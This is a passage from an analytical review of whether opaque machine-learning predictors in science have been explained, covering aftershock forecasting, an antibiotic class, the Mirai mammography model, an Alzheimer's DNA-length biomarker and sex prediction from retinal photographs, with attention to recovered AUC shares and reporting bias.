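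To give Coulomb stress a better chance, Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020) calculated it more realistically for 289 slip models in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?* The simple stress measures still beat the classic Coulomb calculation. They also estimated the number of aftershocks better than the distance-and-slip model, the simplest rule. The slip models came from the same database that DeVries and colleagues had used, so this was not an external validation.

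A coder who read everything available at each date could have recorded the case like this:

| Date | New information | Does performance hold on new data? | Has anyone named the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Network scores 0.849, known stress measures 0.847 | Untested | Yes, a known feature |
| April 2019 | One neuron matches the network, and distance and slip score 0.86 | Untested | Yes, but stress or distance is in doubt |
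| June 2019 | Shah alleges leakage | Cannot tell | No change |
| October 2019 | *Nature* publishes the single-neuron result and Meade accepts the match | Untested, with the allegation noted | No change |
| 2020 | Simple stress measures beat classic Coulomb stress on more slip models | Network still untested | Stress gains some support |

The October entry is a judgement, and a stricter coder could keep "Cannot tell" until somebody checks the split.

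Readers who followed the story through headlines would probably have recorded a deep network that had found something seismologists couldn't see in 2018, and a result that critics had debunked in 2019. The second entry would be wrong too, because the score held up in a repeat analysis and 20 retrainings. The claim that a deep network was needed did fail. The network's makers had also named the matching stress measures when they published, so it was never an opaque predictor under the definition used here. It belongs in the screening log with a reason for its exclusion, but a list of famous cases could easily include it as either an explained predictor or a failed one.

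### Are artifacts common or only memorable?

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 table of reviews includes one by Roberts and colleagues (2021) of models that detect COVID-19 from medical images. It has one of the highest error counts in the table, with problems in all 62 papers examined. These problems include duplicated data and unrepresentative samples, so the figure is not a rate of artifacts alone. Researchers also built these models during an emergency, which makes them a poor guide to other predictors.

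The network that "predicted" beer drinking from knee X-rays was a deliberate demonstration of how easily a network can find an artifact. It also doesn't show what share of published predictors depend on one.

A low error rate can still produce many false discoveries if real ones are rare. Suppose researchers try to predict 1,000 surprising labels, of which 20 leave a real trace in the data, and they succeed on all 20. If an artifact or leak produces a high score for 5% of the other 980, that adds 49 false successes, so 71% of the 69 successes are false. If 200 of the labels left a real trace and the researchers again found them all, 40 of the 240 successes would be false, or 17%. The error rate is 5% in both cases, but the share of false successes also depends on how often a surprising label leaves a real trace, which nobody knows.

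Published artifacts are also an uncertain guide to that 5%, because the strangest ones get the attention and others are never published. Judging by the memorable cases could therefore overstate the problem or miss most of it.

To find out, researchers would have to run the checks on predictors drawn from a sampling frame, much as Kapoor and Narayanan did with civil-war papers. Most of these predictors would be hard to check, however. Among the 535 radiology studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, the code or model was freely available for 14% and the full data for 38%, so outsiders could have fully reanalysed at most about one in seven without the original team's help. Teams that share their code may also be more careful than teams that don't, in which case the error rate among the predictors that outsiders can check would understate the overall rate.

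## Predictors reported as explained and what was tested afterwards

Several teams have announced that they found the signal a scientific predictor uses. Three prominent examples concern antibiotics, breast-cancer risk and a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. For each, the questions are how many candidate explanations the researchers tried, whether they tested the chosen one on fresh data or by intervening, what share of the model's performance that explanation recovered, and whether another group has confirmed it.

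### A structural class of antibiotics

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic they were to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score 12,076,365 compounds.

The team took compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity. A search program trimmed each molecule piece by piece, and the network scored what remained. This left a small substructure that still scored highly on its own. The team called it a rationale and treated compounds that share a rationale as a candidate class.

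"Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning" (2023) reports laboratory tests of 283 compounds. Those active against *Staphylococcus aureus* were concentrated in the candidate classes derived from explanations of the model's predictions. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice. These tests used new data and could easily have failed.

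The tests are better evidence that compounds with a given substructure kill bacteria than that the substructure explains the network's high scores, since the compounds could kill bacteria whatever produced those scores. The trimmed molecules may also be unlike anything in the training data, which would make the network's scores for them harder to trust. Measuring how much of the network's ranking the substructures recover would require ranking compounds by substructure alone and comparing the two rankings. One class can account for only some of the high scores, but finding one good class was enough for Wong and colleagues, who were looking for antibiotics.

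A coder would answer "Yes" when asked whether performance holds on new data, and "Partly" when asked whether anyone has named the signal. But the antibiotic networks were not opaque when published, because the explanation appeared in the same paper. The case therefore belongs in the screening log and not in the count, like the aftershock network. A list of famous successes would probably still include it, since the biotechnology magazine GEN described the discovery as one of the first new classes of antibiotics in 60 years.

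### Mirai and the difference between two breasts

Mirai is a network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from a screening mammogram, which consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. Its developers trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients and published it in 2021 without an explanation, so it counts as an opaque predictor.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) report in *AsymMirai* that they applied Mirai to public datasets with images of only one breast. Mirai needs both, so they used a mirror image of the available breast in place of the missing one. Mirai predicted low risk every time. They then replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other in complete examinations, and Mirai again predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention.

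This intervention on the network itself shows that Mirai's high scores depend on some difference between the breasts. But no real patient has perfectly symmetrical breasts, so part of the effect could come from the edited images being unrealistic.

The group then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's first layers, which turn each image into numerical features, but drops the part that combines the four images in complicated ways. Instead, it compares the left and right features at many locations, takes the largest difference in each of the two views, and averages the two results. The model marks the difference on the mammogram so a radiologist can see where it is.

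The group tested both models on 16,314 patients from EMBED, a collection of mammograms from Emory University. AsymMirai had a one-year AUC of 0.79, against 0.84 for Mirai, and a five-year AUC of 0.66, against 0.71. These AUCs give a recovered share of 0.85 at one year and 0.76 at five. The shares at two, three and four years are 0.79, 0.82 and 0.77. With a cutoff of 0.8, the case would be "Yes" at one and three years and "Partly" at the others, so a coder should choose the year before looking at the scores.

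The abstract calls the two models' performance similar, and the paper notes that their confidence intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of similar performance when both models score the same patients. In the direct comparison, Mirai performed better at every horizon (P = .002 at one year and P < .001 after that).

Asymmetry also appears to be only part of the explanation. The two models' risk scores had a correlation of about 0.70, so each accounts for roughly half of the variance in the other, even though the models share their first layers. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that Mirai does not rely only on asymmetry and that they cannot explain its decision when the models disagree. At three years, the recovered share was 0.85 for White patients and 0.68 for African American patients.

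The lead author described the work more simply in *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*, a news item from the radiology society RSNA. He said that the group could predict cancer "based solely on localized differences between her left and right breast tissue". That is true of AsymMirai, but a reader could easily take it as a description of Mirai.

The abstract also gives a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 patients in whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same tissue at successive examinations. The researchers expected this to work because the model would be spotting abnormal tissue before a tumour developed. That did happen, but most of these patients showed little change between examinations and had a low risk, with a cancer rate of 0.9%, compared with 2.6% in the whole collection. The threshold for "nearly the same tissue" also seems to have been chosen by looking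 at where performance improved. A coder should use the scores for all patients.

Other researchers have since run both models. In *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026), Ding, Su and colleagues ran the released versions on 4,480 examinations from EMBED and 248 from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) also compares them. The shares below use unrounded AUCs.

| Source of the scores | Years ahead | Mirai | AsymMirai | Recovered share |
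|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donnelly and colleagues, EMBED | 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| | 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Ding and colleagues, EMBED | 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| | 5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ding and colleagues, Cedars-Sinai | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| | 5 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| *VMRA-MaR* | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| | 5 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The Duke group trained AsymMirai on other patients from EMBED, whereas Mirai had not been trained on EMBED, so AsymMirai probably had an advantage on that dataset. Neither model had this advantage at Cedars-Sinai, where AsymMirai's five-year score was close to chance. But with only 248 examinations and no confidence intervals, a share of 0.23 means little.

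Ding and colleagues also counted a cancer only if it was diagnosed more than 30 days after the mammogram, which excludes most tumours that the screening itself detected. If AsymMirai is relatively good at detecting tumours already present, this rule would lower its one-year score. They were also promoting their own model, so they had no particular reason to get the best performance from the older ones.

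Other researchers' use of AsymMirai doesn't confirm that it explains Mirai. *Mammo-FM* (2025) adapts AsymMirai's design to new image features and trains the result partly to imitate Mirai, which doesn't test what Mirai itself relies on. *A new Time-decay Radiomics Integrated Network (TRINet)* (2024) quotes AsymMirai's published scores next to those of a reimplemented Mirai but warns that they aren't comparable. Comparing them anyway would give a five-year share of 0.56, based on the reimplemented Mirai's score of 0.787 on a different set of patients.

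Mirai's performance has held up better than the explanation. Its developers validated it on 62,185 patients at seven sites. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study that found AUCs of 0.67 to 0.69 on a private dataset, which is lower than in that validation but well above chance.

For the second question, "Partly" fits best. Earlier work had already linked asymmetry to near-term cancer risk, and asymmetry recovers much of the performance without consistently reaching 0.8. AsymMirai also uses opaque layers from Mirai to determine what counts as a difference, so a radiologist can see where the two breasts differ but not which property of the tissue matters.

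### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The company Prima Mente trained a network called Pleiades on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025), in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, reported that Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease with high accuracy from cell-free DNA, the short pieces that dying cells release into the blood. A classifier built on top of Pleiades combines its outputs for many pieces into one prediction for each person.

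Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the inside of neural networks, worked with Prima Mente to find out what the classifier was using. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes the search in stages.

The researchers first trained small models, called probes, to predict known properties of a DNA fragment from Pleiades' internal numbers. The probes recovered length and methylation well, and position in the genome less well. These results showed what information was available, but not which of it the classifier used.

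The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those internal numbers down into separate features. They calculated how sensitive the prediction was to each feature and found nine that accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier work on Alzheimer's disease had focused on it.

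Finally, the researchers tried to reproduce the performance with a simple logistic regression. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 features. They trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease. They repeatedly resampled these people and kept the 11 features chosen in at least 90% of the repeats. Many of the 11 measured the proportion of fragments shorter than the stretch of DNA that wraps around one protein spool in a cell.

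The test set was 25 people from another cohort, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The researchers put methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from through the same selection procedure:

| Features used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
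| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All of them | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Two points favour the explanation. The training data had about 30 candidate features for every person, so a procedure that picked features by luck would be unlikely to score 0.78 in a new cohort. The choice of length also came from the network, before length was compared with other features.

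The intervals are very wide, however. If the test set had 12 patients and 13 healthy people, the improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 would amount to about nine of the 156 pairs to rank, and reclassifying one person could change that many. The methylation model's poor result may also reflect how hard it is to choose features from 81 people. *Artificial Intelligence and Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiling* (Bahado-Singh, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2022) reported AUCs of 0.949 to 0.998 for detecting Alzheimer's disease from methylation, far above Goodfire's 0.55. That study used different people and measured methylation at individual sites, so Goodfire's result does not refute it.

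The share of Pleiades' performance that length alone recovers depends on Pleiades' score for the same 25 people, which Goodfire's post does not state. *BioByte 146*, from the newsletter Decoding Bio, gives a score of 0.82 for Pleiades in the original preprint. If that score applied to these people, length alone would recover 0.88 of the performance, but the interval around its score of 0.78 corresponds to shares from 0.19 to 1.41. That range is too wide to show whether length explains all of Pleiades' performance or only a small part.

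The researchers also tried no intervention, such as changing the lengths of the fragments given to Pleiades. They did run their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51. This suggests that the signal isn't common to all degenerative brain diseases.

Even if Pleiades relies on length, Goodfire acknowledges that length may track something correlated with the disease rather than the disease itself. For example, blood left standing too long before processing can pick up longer pieces of DNA from bursting white cells, so length would separate patients from healthy people if their samples had been handled differently. Goodfire ranked each person's measurements against one another to reduce such effects, and the test on a second cohort also helps, but neither rules out an artifact.

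A cautious coder would enter "Cannot tell" for whether Pleiades' performance holds on new data until a larger test appears. For the signal, "Partly" is the closest code, because length does better than chance but it is uncertain how much of the signal it recovers. Goodfire describes the biomarkers as a "novel class", so the column for the authors' conclusion would say "Yes, a new feature".

### Who finds the explanations

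None of the three cases supports a plain "Yes" for an opaque predictor, although people cite all of them as successes.

| | Antibiotic class | Mirai | Alzheimer's marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate explanations | Several classes, one singled out | One reported | Three kinds of feature, alone and combined |
| Fresh data or intervention | New compounds, then mice | Mirrored images, new patients | 25 people from another cohort |
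| Recovered share | Not measured | 0.76 to 0.85 in the original study | Uncertain, perhaps 0.88 |
| Test by another group | Not established | Smaller share on EMBED, mixed at Cedars-Sinai | Not established |
| Code for the signal | Partly, but outside the count | Partly | Partly |

The researchers who explained these models also chose which models to explain. Wong and colleagues built their own networks. Goodfire worked with Prima Mente, the company that made Pleiades, and several Prima Mente researchers are co-authors. The Duke group had no part in making Mirai, but it studied Mirai in depth after noticing the effect of mirrored images. A study that begins with a strong clue is more likely to succeed than one that begins without one, and it can't show how often researchers would find a clue in other models.

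Choosing from several models has a similar effect. Suppose ten teams each examine five models, and one model in five has a signal that people can name. On average, the teams will find ten signals in 50 attempts, and about two-thirds of the teams will find at least one. If they write up only the models they explained, readers will see ten successes and no failures. The formula for selective publication describes the same problem, but a team that moved on to a more promising model may not think of the earlier ones as failed studies.

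Some of the researchers also had commercial reasons to publicise a success. Goodfire describes the Alzheimer's result on its *Life Sciences* page as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a model of this kind, and also presents it as a customer story. It would be unlikely to publish such a story about a model it could not explain. Felix Wong, who led the antibiotic study, co-founded Integrated Biosciences, and his colleague James Collins chairs its scientific advisory board. These interests give successes more routes to the public than failures have, but they don't make the results wrong.

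### What would count against the suspicion

The suspicion of reporting and survivorship bias includes the claim that published explanations are weaker than they look. Independent groups could test this by rerunning the explanations on new data, and the claim would be less convincing if most explanations recovered about the same share as before. For Mirai, the reruns on EMBED recovered less, and the outside test was too small to settle the question. The Duke group deserves credit for releasing its code, which made the unflattering comparison possible.

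The other claim is that explained predictors are a lucky minority. Confirming the explanations would not test this claim, because ten explanations could all be correct while researchers had failed to explain 90 other models. Evidence against the claim would have to come from data on failures. If journals regularly published unsuccessful searches and there were still few of them, that would suggest that most attempts succeed. A list of every model that Goodfire or a similar group had agreed to examine, dated before the work began, would be better evidence.

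Some partial failures have been published, but in papers that also reported a positive result. Goodfire published the low scores for methylation and cell type, and Donnelly and colleagues described cases in which a breast implant or a badly positioned breast misled their model. The rejected hypothesis in Dieck and colleagues' letter also appeared alongside a positive result.

The Alzheimer's case offers a chance to observe directly whether results are reported selectively. Goodfire wrote in a January 2026 post that validation in larger groups of people was under way. If the two companies publish the result whatever it shows, even if it is close to chance, that would count against the suspicion that they are. A long silence would be harder to interpret, because planned studies often take years to appear even when nothing has gone wrong.

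## Sex from retinal photographs, a predictor explained in part

Researchers have been trying since 2018 to find out how networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's. They have found several differences between the two, but not enough to account for the networks' performance.

The Google group published its result in a journal that year. Its network reached an AUC of 0.97 on test photographs from both UK Biobank and EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. According to Delavari and colleagues, the group's heat maps for sex highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the sampled photographs and the blood vessels in 71%.

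### Features that specialists already measured

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (January 2020), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues tried to predict sex without a neural network. They used photographs of the right eyes of 112 healthy volunteers, 76 men and 36 women, with an average age of 25.8. They took 39 measurements from each photograph, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc, its position relative to the fovea, and the colour at eight spots around it.

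Twenty-five of the 39 measurements differed between the sexes at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce about two. But 22 of the 25 are colour measurements at neighbouring spots, and some are calculated from others, so they represent far fewer separate findings. In men, red made up a larger share of the colour around the disc, and one of the main arteries ran farther from the fovea. Yamashita and colleagues combined seven measurements in a logistic regression and reported a result of 77.9%.

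That number is an AUC of 0.78. Korot and colleagues list it as one, while Delavari and colleagues call it a classification accuracy. Yamashita's abstract calls it a "discrimination accuracy rate", so anyone who reads only the abstract, for example in UK Biobank's records, will take it for an accuracy. But the measure in the methods section is the area under the curve, and the results section and the plotted curve both give that area as 77.9%.

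The difference matters because guessing "man" every time would be right for 68% of the volunteers. An accuracy of 77.9% would be only about 10 percentage points better.

### Repeating the prediction

Dieck and colleagues replied to this study in June 2020 in a letter with the same title. They wrote that nobody had yet replicated the Google result, but Kim, Noh and colleagues had published a sex predictor that March in *Effects of hypertension, diabetes, and smoking on age and sex prediction* (2020). Kim's team also erased either the fovea or the vessels from photographs and filled in the gap. According to Betzler and colleagues, the AUC fell in both cases.

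Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs and tested several ideas about how it predicted sex. One was that it detected a patchwork in the retina left by the X chromosome. In each cell of a woman with two X chromosomes, one is switched off at random, which could produce such a patchwork. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X, so a network that relied on the patchwork should label their photographs male. The team's network labelled 33 of 36 as female, and they dropped the idea.

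Next they drew boxes around the fovea and the optic disc in 15,000 photographs. The boxes for men and women overlapped too much in size and position to separate the sexes. They also covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares to see where the prediction changed. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of them, and covering the centre of the macula (the area around the fovea) had a noticeable effect in about half. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with a high score, and noticed that the angles between the vessels differed between the sexes.

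They then tested whether people could use that angle. In an online quiz, 210 people read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and judged another 50 without it. The participants were right 54% of the time on average, and the best reached about 70%, compared with 82.9% for the network. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network must be using other features as well, which might even be inconceivable to people.

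They did not find Yamashita's colour differences, probably because they evened out the colour of the photographs before training. Their network's predictions changed a lot when they skipped this step, so colour may still matter to networks that receive it.

In 2021, Korot and colleagues found that their model's accuracy at Moorfields was only 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea. The model was still 77.0% accurate on 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had judged too poor to grade. The signal is therefore still present in photographs that show little fine detail, which fits a difference in colour or brightness better than one in small vessels.

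Betzler's team obtained an AUC of 0.94 in Singapore by combining each person's photographs, and 0.87 from single photographs. The network did better for people under 65 (0.96) than for older people (0.90). On 649 photographs taken at an angle that left out the optic disc, the AUC was 0.69, well below 0.87 but clearly above chance. The disc and its surroundings therefore seem to carry much, but not all, of the signal. These photographs also leave out other things, so the missing disc may not explain the whole fall.

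The same year, Ilanchezian and colleagues used BagNet, a network that scores small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so a reader can see which patches count towards "male" and which towards "female". Delavari and colleagues report that patches on the optic disc mostly counted towards "male" and those on the macula towards "female", and that Ilanchezian's team could not say which features within those areas mattered.

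*Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that Munk's group in Bern got an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina. In December 2023, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (2023) announced a model trained on 131,031 photographs, with an AUC of 0.971 and an accuracy of 92.0%, and released it for free. The institute had tried 16 network designs. If it reported the best design's score on the same photographs it used to choose among them, that score is slightly too high. Still, the model matched Google's result with less than a tenth as many training photographs.

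### Guessing on one set of photographs and testing on another

Delavari and colleagues criticised Yamashita's study for testing about 40 measurements on the same people without allowing for the number of tests. They also noted that features chosen from clinical knowledge may not be the ones a network uses. They took their own ideas from a network and checked them on photographs that had not been used to train it.

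Researchers used 4,746 retinal photographs, divided into training, validation and test sets, to train and test networks that predict sex. The best network had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.79 on its two test sets. A network trained with shuffled sex labels scored 0.48 and 0.42, as expected without data leakage. The researchers then used software to alter photographs until a network became more confident that they came from a man or a woman. The "male" versions gained thick vessels, a sharper optic disc and a dark ring around it. Images altered using a simpler network were easier to interpret, so the ideas about which features differ by sex came from a model with AUCs of only 0.66 and 0.73.

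These observations led to 14 measurable hypotheses. The team tested them all on an exploration set of 100 new photographs and kept nine. They then tested those nine on a verification set of 400 more, correcting for the number of tests, and five passed. The table gives the size of each difference as *d*, the gap between the average man and the average woman in standard deviations.

| Measurement | *d* on exploration set | *d* on verification set | Verified |
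|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of vessel junctions and ends | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel cover, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel cover, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
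| Vessel cover, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every difference shrank, partly because of the selection. With 50 men's and 50 women's photographs, a measurement needed a *d* of about 0.33 to pass the first test, so one with a true *d* of 0.25 could pass only if its difference was exaggerated by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the shrinkage, because the difference in the number of branches fell by about three standard errors. The two sets may also have differed in their patients or in the quality of the photographs.

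The verification's p-values match one-sided tests, which are defensible because the first stage had already fixed the direction of each difference. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and vessel length and vessel cover would no longer pass. All 500 photographs also came from one hospital in Vancouver, so a difference caused by its camera or its patients could appear in both stages. The patient totals imply that five people had photographs in both sets, which is too few to matter much.

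Some findings agree across groups. Yamashita's team and Delavari's both found that the area around the optic disc is darker in men, at least in green and blue light, although they studied different people and chose the measurement differently. Dieck's boxes and Delavari's second stage both gave evidence against the size of the disc as an explanation.

### From a group difference to an AUC

A formula makes it possible to compare these small differences with a network's score. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex, with the same spread. Take one man and one woman at random and subtract her value from his. The result averages *d* standard deviations, and because both values vary, its own spread is √2 standard deviations. The AUC is the chance that the result is above zero:

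AUC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If several measurements are independent of one another, the best combination of them has

*d* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …)

Delavari's five verified differences give a combined *d* of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.65. With the effect sizes from the exploration set, the same five would have given a *d* of 1.8 and an AUC of 0.90. A team that stopped after the first 100 photographs could have believed it had explained most of the Google network's performance.

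Even 0.65 is probably too high because the five are not independent. The number of branches, the number of junctions and the total length all describe how dense the vessels are. If all the vessel measurements are treated as one, with a *d* of 0.30, combining it with the dark ring gives an AUC of about 0.61.

An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a *d* of 2.66. In an eye study on the Japanese island of Kumejima, men averaged 163.7 cm in height and women 151.1 cm, a *d* of about 2.1, which gives an AUC of 0.93. The Google network therefore separated the sexes by their retinas better than height would separate the people in that study. Reaching a *d* of 2.66 would take about 117 independent differences as small as Delavari's.

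A retina seems unlikely to have 117 separate differences of that kind. The network may be using a few larger differences that nobody has measured. It may also combine features in ways the formula leaves out. For example, two features might distinguish the sexes only when considered together. Delavari and colleagues think the network relies on many subtle differences, since specialists would have noticed an obvious one.

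### Teaching people the task

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, added an experiment on people. The team tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts before and after showing them the verified features. Both groups averaged 50% before the training and about 66% after it, according to a news story about the study from the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute.

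This result is better than the one in Dieck's quiz, where the tutorial covered mainly vessel angles. In both experiments, the ophthalmologists did about as well as the other participants.

If participants judged one photograph at a time, an accuracy of 66% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8 and an AUC of 0.72. This AUC is close to the 0.73 of the published study's network and higher than the 0.65 calculated from the five measurements. People may have picked up other cues during training, or the test photographs may have been easier than average.

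So Delavari and colleagues may have explained most of what their own network could do. But they trained it on about 3,300 photographs, while the Google group trained theirs on nearly 1.8 million. Networks trained on more data have generally scored higher at this task, presumably because they learn additional cues that are hard to find in a small sample, and nobody has identified those cues.

### More measurements from Kumejima

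Yamashita's group has continued with measurements made by hand. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Sex determination using color fundus parameters in older adults*, applied 42 of them to people over 40 on Kumejima and got 80.4%, which the group's later papers also call an accuracy. Readers can check that label against the averages and standard deviations in Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*. Their regression scores each eye from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in both groups.

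That is a *d* of 1.26 and an AUC of about 0.81. With a cutoff midway between the averages, the accuracy would be Φ(*d* ÷ 2), or about 74%, so the reported 80.4% fits the AUC, not the accuracy. By the same conversion, Dieck's accuracy of 82.9% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91, so that network was closer to Google's than it appears from the raw numbers. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, not the 97% that Yamashita and colleagues gave in 2026.

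The 2024 study also looked for what explains the score. Men have longer eyes on average, and among men and women separately, longer eyes had slightly more masculine scores, though the correlations were weak (−0.12 and −0.13). Eye length alone separates the sexes in these data with a *d* of about 0.5 and an AUC of 0.64, so it could be only part of the explanation. Height was unrelated to the score within either sex.

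Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, followed 109 schoolchildren from the age of 8.5 to 11.5. The success rate for judging sex rose from 56.3% to 73.1%. An earlier study of children aged 8.5 had found 63.2%, so figures from samples of this size are unstable. But if the differences between boys' and girls' retinas do grow as children approach puberty, they are more likely to be biological than produced by the camera.

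In March 2026 the group compared the scores with smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes. Smokers' retinas looked more masculine overall only because 69.5% of the men smoked, compared with 15.1% of the women. Within each sex, the difference disappeared. The group wrote that its measurements may not capture all the differences between the sexes and that the score still needs testing on people from outside Kumejima.

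### Eyes with diabetic damage

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar control and severity of disease, so that the networks could not easily infer sex from these. The networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Heat maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The team suggested that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, and said the specific features remain unclear.

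The team contrasted these maps with those from its own study of healthy eyes, which had highlighted the same areas in both sexes. But Ilanchezian's team had also found that the macula counted towards "female" and the disc towards "male", so the pattern may have little to do with diabetes. The 2025 paper stops at the stage that produced 14 hypotheses in 2023, and nine of those later failed one test or the other.

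### Three ways to code the case

The performance holds on new data. Networks built by different groups on different populations all predicted sex well above chance, and Korot's model did so at an outside hospital.

On whether anyone has named the signal, the evidence includes these recovered shares, measured against the Google network's 0.97:

| Named signals | AUC | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
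| Yamashita's 39 measurements, 112 volunteers | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 42 measurements, 1,653 eyes on Kumejima | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Delavari's five differences, if independent | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| People after training | about 0.72 | about 0.47 |

No two rows use the same photographs, and the Google network was not run on any of them. The choice of network matters as much as the choice of signals. Betzler's network had an AUC of 0.87 on single photographs of Singaporeans over 40, who are probably more like the people of Kumejima than Google's patients are. Against that score, the 42 measurements recover 0.82 of the performance, which would count as "Yes" with a cutoff of 0.8. But Betzler's test photographs included diseased eyes and views of the outer retina, which made the network's task harder, while the Kumejima study left out diseased eyes. Calculating the share fairly would require running a network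 on the Kumejima photographs.

A strict coder could require a comparison of that kind, or an experiment that changes one named feature and leaves the rest of the photograph alone. Kim's erased vessels and Dieck's grey squares show which regions matter, but not which property of those regions matters. Neither a comparison nor a single-feature experiment has tied any of the named features to a strong network, so the strict code would be "No, despite a search". A lenient coder would enter "Partly", because simple models and trained people do well above chance.

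Someone working from publicity would probably enter "Yes, a new feature". In the Vancouver institute's story, the lead researcher, Ipek Oruç, says the research "opens the black box of AI". Further down, she says the gap between 66% and 100% means more differences remain to be discovered.

Suppose a tally has nine other cases, of which researchers have explained three. The strict coder would count this case as unexplained and report 3 of 10, or 30%. The headline reader would count it as explained and report 4 of 10, or 40%. The lenient coder would count it as partly explained, which gives 30% if the tally treats partial explanations as unexplained, 40% if it treats them as explained, and 36% if it counts this one as 0.6 of a case. "Partly" seems the fairest code, because two groups found a darker area around the disc in men and people can learn to use the features. All three readers have the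 same papers, so the gap between 30% and 40% comes from how they code this one case.

### A mystery that researchers kept working on

This record is evidence against the claim that researchers always drop unexplained predictors. Besides Google's, at least nine groups have trained networks to predict sex from retinal photographs: those of Kim, Dieck, Korot, Betzler, Munk and Ilanchezian, the Vancouver group, the National Institute of Informatics, and Gerrits's team, which used data from Qatar. At least three groups, in Kagoshima, Bonn and Vancouver, have proposed specific features and tested them. These groups also published ideas that failed, including the X-chromosome pattern and the size of the optic disc.

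A single case can disprove a universal claim without showing how often researchers persist. This one was also unusually easy to follow up because photographs and labels were readily available.

A fairer test would count the later papers that tried to replicate or explain the sex prediction, and do the same for the Google group's predictions of body mass index and diastolic blood pressure. Those came from the same paper, but the heat maps gave no clear lead for explaining them. If sex has a dozen follow-ups and the others have one or two, attention went to the prediction that was most surprising and had the clearest lead, and the less striking ones may have been dropped after all.

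## Race from medical images, a predictor followed up without an agreed explanation

Researchers can partly explain how networks predict sex from retinal images, but they have made less progress on how networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Several teams have published conflicting explanations.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. They used three collections, from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, covering about 209,000 patients, and limited the labels to Asian, Black and White. The researchers treat race as a social category, and a network that predicts it need not be detecting anything biological. Groups of patients may also differ in their health, their care or the machines that took their images.

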